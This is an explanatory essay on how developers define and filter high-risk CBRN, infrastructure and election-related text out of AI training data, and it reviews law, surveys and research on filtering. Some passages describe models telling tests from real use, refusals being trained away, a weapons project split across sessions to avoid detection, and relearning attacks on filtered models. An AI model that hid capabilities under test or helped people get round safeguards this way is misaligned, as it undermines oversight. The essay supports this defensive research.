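# Defining and Identifying High-Risk Content in AI Training Data: CBRN, Critical Infrastructure and Democratic Processes

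## What data filtering is and why "high-risk" has to be defined

Data filtering is the removal of selected text from a language model's training data before training starts. Developers have long filtered for quality, removing spam, duplicates and garbled pages. More recently, some have also filtered for safety, trying to remove text from which a model could learn, for instance, how to make a nerve agent. Such text is usually called "high-risk content", but the term has no settled meaning, which causes much of the difficulty in filtering for safety.

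A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and forum threads. The collection is called the training corpus, and this first and largest stage of learning is called pretraining. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read that much. Nobody reads the whole corpus, so a program has to find whatever a developer wants to remove, and it needs a rule exact enough to apply to hundreds of millions of documents.

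### What filtering changes that later safeguards leave alone

Most safeguards act on a model that has already learned the dangerous material. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer gives a pretrained model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes the model's propensity (how it tends to behave) much more than its knowledge. A user who finds a wording that the training did not cover may still get the answer, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can often train the refusals away with modest effort.

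Output monitoring uses a second program to read the model's answers, and often the users' requests, and block the dangerous ones. This can be effective while the model runs on the developer's own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the monitor. Unlearning is closer to filtering in its aim, since it is further training intended to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. But by then that knowledge is intertwined with everything else the model has learned, and the training may only suppress it, leaving it recoverable.

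Filtering comes before all of these. If it works, the model never learns the dangerous material, so a prompt cannot extract it, and any copy of the weights has the same gap. This makes filtering especially attractive for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, notes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Developers who cannot fully trust tests of the finished model have some reason to want control over its training data.

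These advantages have limits. A capable model may work out a missing fact from what remains in the corpus. A model with a search tool can look up the removed document, and an attacker who already has the document can paste it into the conversation or train the model on it. A developer can switch off a monitor for a vetted vaccine laboratory, but a filtered model has the same gap for every user. Mistakes are also expensive to correct, because material the filter missed is already in the model by the time anyone notices, and restoring material it wrongly removed means training again.

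### Classifiers, thresholds, precision and recall

To find high-risk documents, developers usually use a classifier, a program that reads a document and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to belong to a given category. They choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. The filter's precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the category, and its recall is the share of documents in the category that it flags.

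In a hypothetical example of the trade-off between the two, a developer runs the same classifier at two thresholds on a sample of 10,000 documents, 100 of which are hazardous.

| Threshold | Removed | Hazardous among them | Precision | Recall | Harmless documents lost | Hazardous documents left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 | 80 | 53% | 80% | 70 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 95 | 24% | 95% | 305 | 5 |

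Lowering the threshold catches 15 more hazardous documents but also removes 235 more harmless ones. In a corpus of 400 million documents with the same proportions, the higher threshold would leave 800,000 hazardous documents in place, and the lower one would remove about 12 million harmless ones. Whether either result is acceptable depends on how much harm one missed document can do and how valuable the harmless documents removed were, which the classifier does not measure.

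Hazardous documents are probably also rarer than one in a hundred. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 were hazardous and the classifier performed as well as before at the 0.9 threshold. It would catch 8 of them and still remove about 70 harmless documents, so precision would drop to roughly one in ten simply because hazardous documents were rarer.

Both figures also depend on how someone decides which documents "really belong". Under a wider definition, 200 documents in the sample from the first row of the table might count as hazardous, made up of the original 100 and another 100 borderline cases. If 50 of the borderline cases were already among the 150 documents the filter removed, precision would be 130 out of 150, or 87%, and recall would be 130 out of 200, or 65%, even though the same filter removed the same documents. Two developers who report 87% and 53% precision may therefore be running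 identical software under different definitions, and a reader cannot compare their results without knowing those definitions.

### Where the three domains come from

CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks), critical infrastructure and democratic processes form a group because of European law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly, models capable and widespread enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Few companies develop such models. In a statement on the page *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the accompanying code of practice wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 such companies.

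*Recital 110* in the Act's preamble, published in the European Commission's online edition, describes what systemic risk might include and mentions the three domains in different places. "Disruptions of critical sectors" and "negative effects on democratic processes" appear near the top, among the harms that a model might cause. CBRN comes further down, among matters that international approaches have identified for attention, with a remark about lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. Critical infrastructure is named in a clause about models that use tools and control physical systems, separately from offensive cyber capabilities. The recital also lists "the potential to remove guardrails", the weakness of refusal training described above, among the factors that influence the risk.

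Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, sorted this material into four categories: disruptions of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, CBRN and other serious risks to public health and safety, and harmful bias and discrimination. The first category covered digital and other critical infrastructure, including harm through cyberattacks, and the second covered civil discourse and electoral procedures.

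These categories pose very different problems for someone building a filter. CBRN covers a family of weapons and the technical knowledge behind them, so a specialist can read a laboratory protocol and give a reasoned opinion on whether it belongs in the category. Critical infrastructure is a target, and the knowledge that would help an attacker is mostly the same knowledge that engineers use to keep the water running. Democratic processes are things a society wants to protect, and the ways to damage them include persuasion and rumour, which require little more of a model than a good command of ordinary language. The legislators rightly described harms rather than documents, but a filter has only documents to work with.

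The Act left the practical detail to a code of practice, which developers may choose to sign. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI), reorganises the list and singles out four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CBRN is unchanged. Critical infrastructure now appears mainly as a possible target of a serious cyberattack, and democratic processes as something that large-scale manipulation could undermine.

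The change brings the categories closer to capabilities, which developers can test, but it also alters what they cover. Instructions for wrecking an electrical substation with hand tools concern critical infrastructure but have little to do with cyber offence. A web page with the wrong polling date could mislead voters, but training on it would hardly make a model better at manipulation. A developer filtering by the recital's categories would therefore remove somewhat different text from one using the Code's.

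The Code covers filtering only briefly. It lists filtering and cleaning the training data as one example of a safety mitigation, alongside measures such as monitoring inputs and outputs, and leaves developers to choose what to filter. The drafters did set a general direction, asking for "targeted methods that specifically address risks while maintaining beneficial capabilities". In the terms of the worked example, they asked for both high recall and high precision.

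### What experts expected of filtering in 2024

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts to take a survey, and 76 answered. The survey remains useful because the same people answered the same question about filtering for each domain. Of the respondents, 29 worked on AI safety, 14 on discrimination and bias, 13 on democratic processes, 12 on CBRN and 8 on critical infrastructure. They rated their agreement that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each kind of risk, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". One of the measures was data curation, which included filtering.

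For CBRN, 54 of the 76 respondents (71%) agreed that data curation would help, compared with 39 (51%) for critical sectors and 31 (41%) for democratic processes. Curation ranked 13th of 27 measures for CBRN and 23rd for each of the other two domains. For bias, 50 respondents (66%) agreed that it would help, and 47% agreed strongly, a larger share than for any other measure against that risk. Unlearning, the nearest alternative, did worse than curation in every category, with 50% agreement for CBRN and 16% for democratic processes.

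The written comments followed the same pattern. Several respondents thought data curation was promising against CBRN risks, but some doubted that it would do much to protect critical infrastructure or democratic processes. Several also said that "high-risk" content is difficult to define and identify. Of the 24 who commented on the feasibility of the measures, some called filtering labour-intensive and feared that it would damage a model's general abilities. Even so, only 3.7% of respondents marked data curation as not feasible.

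Each respondent also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, and a third included data curation. Judging by the published chart, about 5 of the 29 AI safety experts picked it, compared with about 20 of the other 47 respondents. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that people who study the harms themselves were no more sceptical of data curation than the AI safety experts were.

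The same 76 people rated both CBRN and democratic processes, so the 30-point gap in agreement means that at least 23 of them agreed about CBRN but not about democratic processes. A gap that large would also be hard to put down to chance in a random sample of this size, where each percentage would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, but these respondents were not a random sample. The team invited people for their recognised contributions, three-quarters of those invited did not answer, and only about 6 respondents worked in industry, where the people who would run such a filter are.

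The survey provides little evidence of what specialists in a single domain believe. The percentages above come from all 76 respondents, so the CBRN figure mostly reflects the opinions of people who do not work on CBRN. Separating out the specialists would not help much. There are 8 experts on critical infrastructure, so each accounts for 12.5 percentage points, and if 4 of them favoured a measure, the true share among a larger population of such experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

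The questionnaire's assumptions matter more here than its sample size. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that the law required each measure, developers carried it out well and a capable regulator oversaw it. This is a sensible way to compare 27 measures on their merits, but developers can only filter well once somebody has decided what to remove. The ratings assume that this decision has been made, though respondents described it as hard in their comments. The 71% is best read as a judgement that filtering would help against CBRN risks if "high-risk" content were already defined. Respondents were also stating expectations, because they answered before the main experiments with filtered pretraining data.

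### Why the definition is hard to apply

The most obvious obstacle is cost. If a capable model spent one second on each of 400 million documents, a single machine would need almost 13 years. Developers can spread the work over many machines and use cheaper classifiers for most of it, but it still costs money and has to be repeated whenever the definition changes. Expert time is scarcer than computing time. Deciding whether a virology paper would really help an attacker requires a virologist, and few virologists have time to label web pages.

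Filters make errors because high-risk content is rare, and those errors affect some kinds of documents more than others. A classifier that has learned to associate technical vocabulary with danger will remove careful, useful documents such as textbooks and safety data sheets, which are some of the best writing in a corpus on their subjects. The model can then become worse at medicine or engineering without becoming much safer, a loss of ability that some of the survey's respondents feared. A classifier built from English examples may also miss dangerous instructions in Russian or Portuguese that it would catch in English, and a list of forbidden English words will miss nearly all of them. A developer can only detect these failures by having people label samples in each language, which brings back the cost of human labeling.

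Context is the hardest problem to deal with, because more money does not solve it. Households need the warning never to mix bleach with acid, but it also tells the reader how to make a toxic gas. A security notice about a flaw in a pump controller is meant for the operators who must repair it, but attackers can read it too. A fact-checker who corrects a false claim about voting by post has to repeat the claim. In each case, the sentence a classifier would pick out is the same in the harmful document and the protective one. The documents differ in their surrounding text, their readers, and what those readers could already find elsewhere, but the classifier has access only to the surrounding text.

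## Tests for calling a text hazardous

A filtering rule needs a property that hazardous texts have and other texts lack. The five main candidates are the subject of the text, whether it gives instructions someone could follow, how much it adds to what people can already find, its measured effect on a model trained on it, and the intent of its author or user. These tests often give conflicting answers for the same document.

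### Information hazards

The usual term for dangerous knowledge is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He classified these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of his types matter for filtering. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without specifics, such as the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even from public information, when somebody singles out one potent possibility among the many that an attacker would otherwise have to search through.

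Bostrom's definition is too wide to serve as a filtering rule. Chemistry textbooks and road maps both enable some agents to cause harm. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can hurt people, but he left open how serious each one is and how it compares with the benefits of the same knowledge.

Bostrom's definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it excludes false information. A page with an invented polling date is an obvious concern before an election, but it is not an information hazard in his sense, so a rule for democratic processes needs another basis.

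### Subject matter

The simplest rule is to remove everything on a dangerous subject. A classifier can usually judge the subject from the text alone, specialists tend to agree on it, and the rule catches general ideas as well as detailed data. The rule is also hard to evade, since an author can disguise the purpose of a virology paper much more easily than its subject.

A subject-matter rule also excludes much harmless material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied such a rule to users' requests when it released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. Anthropic then rewrote the rule to allow benign uses, and the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85% in its own tests. The newer rule still covers virology, toxicology and molecular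 design, which Anthropic says leaves the model unusable for professional biology research.

Some of that loss is unavoidable because useful research can involve the same pathogens and toxins as dangerous work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic could correct its rule within weeks, and its users got an answer from another model in the meantime. A developer who removes the same subjects from a training corpus has no such quick remedy.

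### Usable detail

A narrower rule would keep facts and remove instructions. It would keep a history of chemical warfare, for example, but remove a synthesis route with quantities and temperatures. The removed material is close to what Bostrom calls a data hazard, and the rule fits a common intuition that knowing about a weapon is very different from knowing how to build one. It would also keep most of the journalism, history and policy writing that a subject-matter rule would remove.

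The rule misses idea hazards. A reader with enough training can work out the details from a general idea, and a capable model may be able to do the same for a reader without training. Whether a text counts as fact or instruction also depends on the reader. A virologist can follow the methods section of a virology paper as instructions, but most other people would understand little of it, so whoever labels the documents has to decide which reader to assume. The rule would also remove protective texts, such as a security notice that specifies exactly what operators need to repair.

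### What the text adds to what is easy to find

A third kind of rule measures what a text adds to the information already within easy reach. If every university library holds a book, removing one more description of its contents seems to have drawbacks but no benefit. Anthropic used a similar idea in explaining its biology safeguards, where "significant uplift" to a malicious actor meant capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else. Of the five tests, this one is closest to the purpose of filtering, which is to avoid making harm easier than it already was.

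Testing whether a text adds anything to what is already available fails when a developer applies the test page by page. Suppose a thousand web pages explain the same dangerous step. Each page adds nothing to the other 999, so the developer keeps all thousand, and the model learns the step thoroughly. The test makes sense only when applied to a piece of knowledge, and if the developer finds that knowledge hazardous, they must remove it everywhere it occurs.

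"Easy to find" also depends on who is looking. An expert may find a fact quickly because she knows what to search for, while a novice would never think of the question. A model that has learned the fact can supply both the question and the answer. Bostrom made a similar point about attention hazards when he argued that it is a mistake to assume repeating a public idea can do no further harm. This test also requires someone to carry out the search, and the result can change whenever a new website or a more capable open-weight model appears.

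### Measured effect on a trained model

One way to measure how dangerous a document is to learn from is to train one model with it and one without it, test both on the hazardous capability, and take the difference in their scores as the document's effect. Doing this for every document in a corpus of 400 million would require 400 million extra training runs, so researchers use approximations. Data attribution methods estimate the difference from a single trained model, typically by calculating how its answers would change if the document had counted for slightly more or less during training. Another approach, which needs less compute, compares the losses of an ordinary model and one trained on hazardous material, where loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It flags documents that the model trained on hazardous material predicts much better.

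Measurement can correct expert opinion about which texts matter, but someone still has to choose what to measure, and that requires deciding what counts as hazardous. If the measure is a set of virology questions, the texts with the largest effect will be the ones that teach virology well. A single document rarely changes a model enough for the effect to stand out from the random variation between training runs, and an effect found in a small model may not hold in a large one. So far, the clearest measurements compare models trained on whole corpora with and without some category of text.

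### Intent

People usually judge dangerous knowledge by what someone intends to do with it, and intent is often the only difference between a vaccine project and a weapons project. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) included intent in their proposed definition of AI weaponization to separate a terrorist group's misuse from a researcher's legitimate study of toxicology. But they wrote that intent is "difficult to prove and insufficient for prevention", so their definition also counts an AI system as weaponized if it has the immediate capability to cause harm, whatever its developer intended.

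Intent is harder still to use on a training corpus. When a developer filters the data, the model does not yet have users whose intent could be examined. The author's intent is a poor guide to what a later reader will do. A filter can remove manuals whose authors say they want to kill people, but a rule that relies on such statements will miss careful technical writing by people with no harmful purpose, which may be far more useful to an attacker.

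Even a company with access to users' conversations may be unable to tell whether their research is meant to protect people or harm them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. In another, a user drafted a grant application to study how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The results would be useful for either weakening or strengthening a virus.

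Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas. Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate or nefarious. Much of its suspicion came from evidence outside the science, such as accounts that hid their location and resellers that routed traffic around regional blocks. A training corpus contains little evidence of this kind beyond the authors' institutes, which a published paper may list.

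Authors may not know that their research serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gave the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons but told most of them nothing about its overall aim. They believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A text can therefore be part of weapons work even if its author's intentions were innocent.

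### Aggregation

Dangerous knowledge can be spread across several documents. Suppose a hospital's annual report names the substation that supplies it, a utility's notice gives the week when the backup line will be out of service, and a council's minutes mention that the hospital's generator needs repair. None of these documents would worry a reviewer on its own, but a model that has learned all three might tell a user in which week a single fault would leave the hospital without power.

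This is the problem of aggregation. A rule that judges documents one at a time cannot solve it at any threshold, because the hazard comes from combining them. A developer cannot check every combination either, since a corpus of 400 million documents contains about 80 quadrillion pairs and far more sets of three, which the hospital example requires.

The best recent examples of a harmful purpose spread across harmless-looking pieces come from the use of models rather than their training. Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen developing guidance software for rockets and missiles had split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. A Russian buyer of goods for military customers sent requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each unremarkable by itself. Anthropic could connect the pieces because they came from linked accounts,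 a link that documents in a web corpus lack.

Anthropic also reported that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could give the new model dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers contained little about those subjects. The company says this happens because general reasoning ability carries over to every field. Its report gives no figures for this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging rivals from copying its models, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is true, a strong enough model could fill in some of what a filter had removed from its training data.

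In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found some evidence on the other side. They trained language models on a corpus after removing about 8% of its documents, using a list of terms drawn from papers on dual-use biology. On multiple-choice questions, the models showed no sign of having rebuilt the missing knowledge from the remaining text. A broad filter can remove dangerous text along with many of the harmless pieces from which a model could reconstruct it, which supports using subject matter as a test despite its drawbacks. But the models had only 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were weaker than other open models of similar size. A more capable model would presumably be better at putting the pieces together.

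### Knowledge and propensity

Experiments on the effect of filtering have produced seemingly contradictory results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of open research problems, noted that harmful data in pretraining sometimes improves and sometimes worsens the safety of the finished system.

Filtering out toxic and generally harmful text produced surprising results. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. They gave every model the same safety training, then trained it further on school mathematics problems, a harmless step that tends to make models refuse less often. After this, the model originally trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one originally trained only on text scored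 0 complied with 43.8%.

When Maini and colleagues put back moderately unsafe text, rewritten to explain its risks, the model's compliance with harmful requests fell to 33.6%. Adding invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses such requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why the requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The researchers inferred that a model never trained on unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The comparison does not fully isolate that cause, because keeping only the safest text also removes much ordinary factual material.

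In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by holding the clean text constant. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a cleaned web corpus plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, with the posts making up between 0 and 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture and scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

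Training with 10% toxic forum text made the untreated model worse on one set of prompts, where it scored 49.50 against 41.40 for the clean model. The order reversed when the researchers steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as they generated text. With weak steering, the model trained on toxic data scored 16.25 and the clean model scored 36.30. Conventional preference training also worked better on the model trained on toxic data (27.45 against 38.86), but after ordinary fine-tuning the two models scored almost the same.

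Li and colleagues attribute this to the model representing toxicity more distinctly when it has been trained on many examples, which lets a developer suppress toxicity without disturbing much else. But when forum text exceeded 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering began to rise again. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker than the evidence on tone. Under strong steering, attackers succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the model trained on toxic data and on 46% against the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that chance could plausibly produce.

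Results for knowledge and skills were the opposite. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) treated Korean as an unwanted skill in models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on only the English. The researchers then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a new model that had never seen Korean to imitate the oracle in the same way.

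When Lee and colleagues gave all three models some Korean to learn from, the formerly bilingual model picked it up quickly, while the fresh model learned about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same when multiplication and division were the unwanted skills and addition and subtraction were the ones to keep. Two models can therefore behave alike while one of them still holds the unwanted knowledge. They turned this finding into a method that suppresses the skill, partly scrambles the model with random noise, and retrains it on the suppressed model's outputs. At its strongest setting, the method matched a perfectly filtered model's resistance to relearning, using 60 to 80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

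Korean is an easy target because it is easy to tell from English. O'Brien and colleagues ran a more realistic test using the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of questions on proxy knowledge, which is close to hazardous knowledge but safe enough to publish. Their filtered models still resisted relearning after attackers had trained them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

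To reconcile these findings, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that whether filtering works depends on what it targets. Scientific and engineering knowledge is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning it. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. Some exposure to bad behaviour may even help the model avoid it, as Maini and Li and their colleagues had proposed.

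O'Brien and colleagues presented this as a conjecture, using the words "speculate" and "hypothesize". None of the four studies varied the kind of content while keeping the model, the filter and the attack the same. They also measured different outcomes. Maini and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a harmful request, whereas O'Brien and colleagues counted how often it answered correctly. A filtered model could comply more often but answer fewer questions correctly, in which case the results would not conflict. A decisive experiment would filter both kinds of text from one corpus and measure both outcomes in the same models.

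The distinction also leaves out general skills such as persuasion and programming. These are more than tendencies, but a model does not learn them from a few rare documents. The Korean experiment shows that withholding a whole skill can work when all the text that teaches it is easy to recognise, which is hardly true of persuasion.

If the conjecture is right, filtering should work best on CBRN text, where much of the danger lies in exact protocols and data. It should work for rare facts about critical infrastructure, such as the weaknesses of a particular control system, but not for the general engineering and programming skill that an attacker would also need. It should help least with democratic processes, because a model can learn to mislead or persuade from ordinary prose, and removing examples of manipulation might make the model harder to correct. The experts whom Uuk and colleagues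 surveyed in 2024 ranked the domains in the same order. Only the prediction for biology has had anything close to a direct test.

### Five documents under five tests

The table shows how the tests disagree on five invented documents, all of them harmless in the ordinary sense that a library could lend them out. The verdicts assume a subject-matter rule that covers all three domains broadly. The measured-effect verdicts are predictions based on the conjecture about knowledge and propensity.

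| Document | Subject matter | Usable detail | Adds to what is easy to find | Measured effect | Author's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report of a past nerve-gas attack | Remove: chemical weapons | Keep: describes victims and arrests, not methods | Keep: widely reported | Keep: teaches little chemistry | Keep: to inform |
| Virology textbook chapter | Remove: pathogens | Unclear: general laboratory methods, no full protocol | Keep: in any university library | Remove: raises scores on virology questions | Keep: to teach |
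| Regulator's report on a chlorine leak at a waterworks | Remove: water supply | Remove: lists the failures in order | Remove: the only full account | Unclear: rare facts, but no test for them | Keep: to prevent a repeat |
| Utility's planning map, with a table of overloaded lines | Remove: electricity grid | Keep: no instructions | Remove: not collected elsewhere | Unclear: rare facts, but no test for them | Keep: to plan repairs |
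| Handbook on political persuasion | Remove: elections | Remove: step-by-step advice | Keep: many similar books | Keep: the skill is everywhere in ordinary prose | Keep: to help campaigners |

A test based on subject matter classifies all five documents as hazardous and one based on the author's intent classifies none of them that way, so neither helps a developer choose among them. The table has no column for the user's intent because there is no information to enter.

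Many people would hesitate between two of the tests, which give opposite results for the map and the handbook. A developer who tests for usable detail removes the handbook, which is all instructions, and keeps the map, which contains none. One who tests for what a text adds to available information keeps the handbook, because any bookshop sells the same instructions, and removes the map, because it may be the only place where an attacker could learn which lines are close to failing.

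The textbook chapter looks the most hazardous when judged by measured effect because it teaches its material well, as medical students need it to. A large effect shows only that a text teaches something well, so a developer has to decide separately whether that knowledge is dangerous. The news report looks the safest, but it could still create an attention hazard if it made clear which of several possible methods had worked.

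Aggregation can reveal information that no single text in the corpus contains, even if every verdict in the table is correct. For example, if the leak report names a faulty type of valve and the utility also publishes a list of the sites that use it, a reader with the planning map could work out which of those sites depend on an overloaded line.

A classifier reading one document can apply only the tests for subject matter and usable detail with any confidence. Judging what a text adds requires comparing it with everything else in print, and measuring its effect requires trained models. When developers write the rule, they can still use the tests for added information and effect to decide which subjects to include and how much detail is too much.

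## Writing the rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear text

Each of the four CBRN fields has its own kind of official definition, and officials wrote none of them to sort text for a language model. A developer might expect a ready-made rule here more than in other domains, because governments have regulated these weapons for decades and have often had to decide which experiments, substances and documents are dangerous.

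| | What the official definition picks out | What officials use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Experiments, by their likely outcome | Deciding which research to fund |
| Chemical | Substances, by name or structure | Inspecting factories and controlling trade |
| Nuclear | Information, by what it reveals | Keeping secrets |
| Radiological | Radioactive sources, by strength | Guarding and handling equipment |

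A filter removes information, but only the nuclear definition is about information, and most data labelers could not use it because its details are secret. The chemical, biological and radiological definitions are about experiments, substances or equipment, so a developer has to turn them into rules about documents.

### Biology: experiments with dangerous outcomes

US policy on dangerous biology uses two main terms. "Dual-use research of concern" is life-science research that could foreseeably produce knowledge or products someone could directly misuse to cause serious, widespread harm. "Gain-of-function research" gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of this research is harmless, and officials reserve "dangerous gain-of-function research" for work that makes a harmful biological agent more dangerous.

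Under a 2012 policy, officials looked for dual-use research of concern among projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and that aimed at, or were likely to produce, one of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Separate guidance from 2017 covered work that might create a pandemic pathogen. In May 2024 the government merged the two systems. It greatly lengthened the list of agents for dual-use research and kept a second category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Researchers had to recognise work in this second category by predicting how a pathogen would behave in a human population.

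The merged policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it and to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the order had broadened the definition of such work, and that by September its deadlines had passed without a new policy. The University of Maine's *DURC and PEPP*, a guidance page for researchers, warned that the government had rescinded one of its notices on the subject while it revised the policy.

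The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It carries the date 20 July 2026, and the administration published it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) (NIH, the National Institutes of Health, is the main US funder of medical research). Research now counts as dangerous gain-of-function work if it meets both parts of a definition. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes with a biological agent:

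- making the agent's effects more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", for example to public health, farming or the economy.

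The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The big change is that the list of agents is gone. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of scientific societies, describes this as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of research. The new approach can cover an agent that nobody thought to list, but it is much less convenient for someone building a filter, because a program can't look up consequences the way it looks up names.

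The policy has a wider category of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund only after an independent national body has reviewed it. Research falls into this category if relevant experts would generally expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", rather than think it possible but highly unlikely. Two virologists could easily disagree about where that line falls. The researcher decides first, then a panel of at least five experts at the institution, and then the national body.

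If these reviewers often disagree, labellers applying the same definition to web pages would probably disagree more, since they would have less information. The policy contains no figures on agreement, but the U.S. Government plans checks that could eventually show how reliable the definition is. White House officials may review a subset of studies for consistency across agencies, and the national body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not covered. As of October 2026, the definition has hardly been used, because funding agencies have until November to issue guidance to institutions, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until they have done so and the review system exists.

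The policy would not work as a rule for text even if reviewers agreed perfectly. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, but a paper on designing new agents by computer might be exactly what a developer wants to exclude from a corpus. The definition also centres on changing an agent, so it would mostly not cover instructions for growing an existing pathogen unaltered, however useful they might be to an attacker.

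In other places the definition is too broad for a filter. Adapting a virus to a different host is one of the seven outcomes, but scientists have also made weakened live vaccines this way. Reviewers can let such work through because they have a full proposal from which to weigh its medical benefits and judge its likely consequences. A labeller who sees one page from a web crawl has little information for making the same judgement.

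Borrowing the definition is also circular. The policy counts information hazards, a term Bostrom introduced, among the possible negative consequences of research, so reviewers have to decide whether information is dangerous in order to decide whether an experiment is. A developer who consulted the policy to find out which information is dangerous would still have to make that judgment themselves.

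The seven outcomes could still make a useful checklist. A developer could ask labellers whether a document explains how to produce one of them in an agent that causes serious disease. This question would test both subject matter and usable detail, the two criteria that a classifier can apply to a single document. The developer would need a separate rule for text about obtaining and growing agents that are already dangerous.

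### Chemistry: lists of substances

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount that suit that use. Inspectors cannot know what every factory owner intends, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that countries must declare and control. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

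A list is useful for a filter because experts have already debated the entries and a program can search a corpus for them with little computation. But a chemist can often change a molecule slightly and produce a substance that no list mentions. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly address this by describing whole families of related molecules. Even so, member states had to extend Schedule 1 in 2019, after a 2018 attack in England with a type of nerve agent that it did not cover.

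A search for the listed names would also return many ordinary industrial documents. Manufacturers use Schedule 3 chemicals to make plastics, pesticides and dyes, so the names appear in patents, safety data sheets and shipping rules. Other industrial chemicals, including at least one gas that armies used in the First World War, are on no schedule because they are too common to control in this way. A match shows only that a document mentions a substance. An arms-control report may name every chemical in Schedule 1 without helping anyone make one. The search would also miss a recipe that identifies a chemical only by a code number or trade name that isn't on the list.

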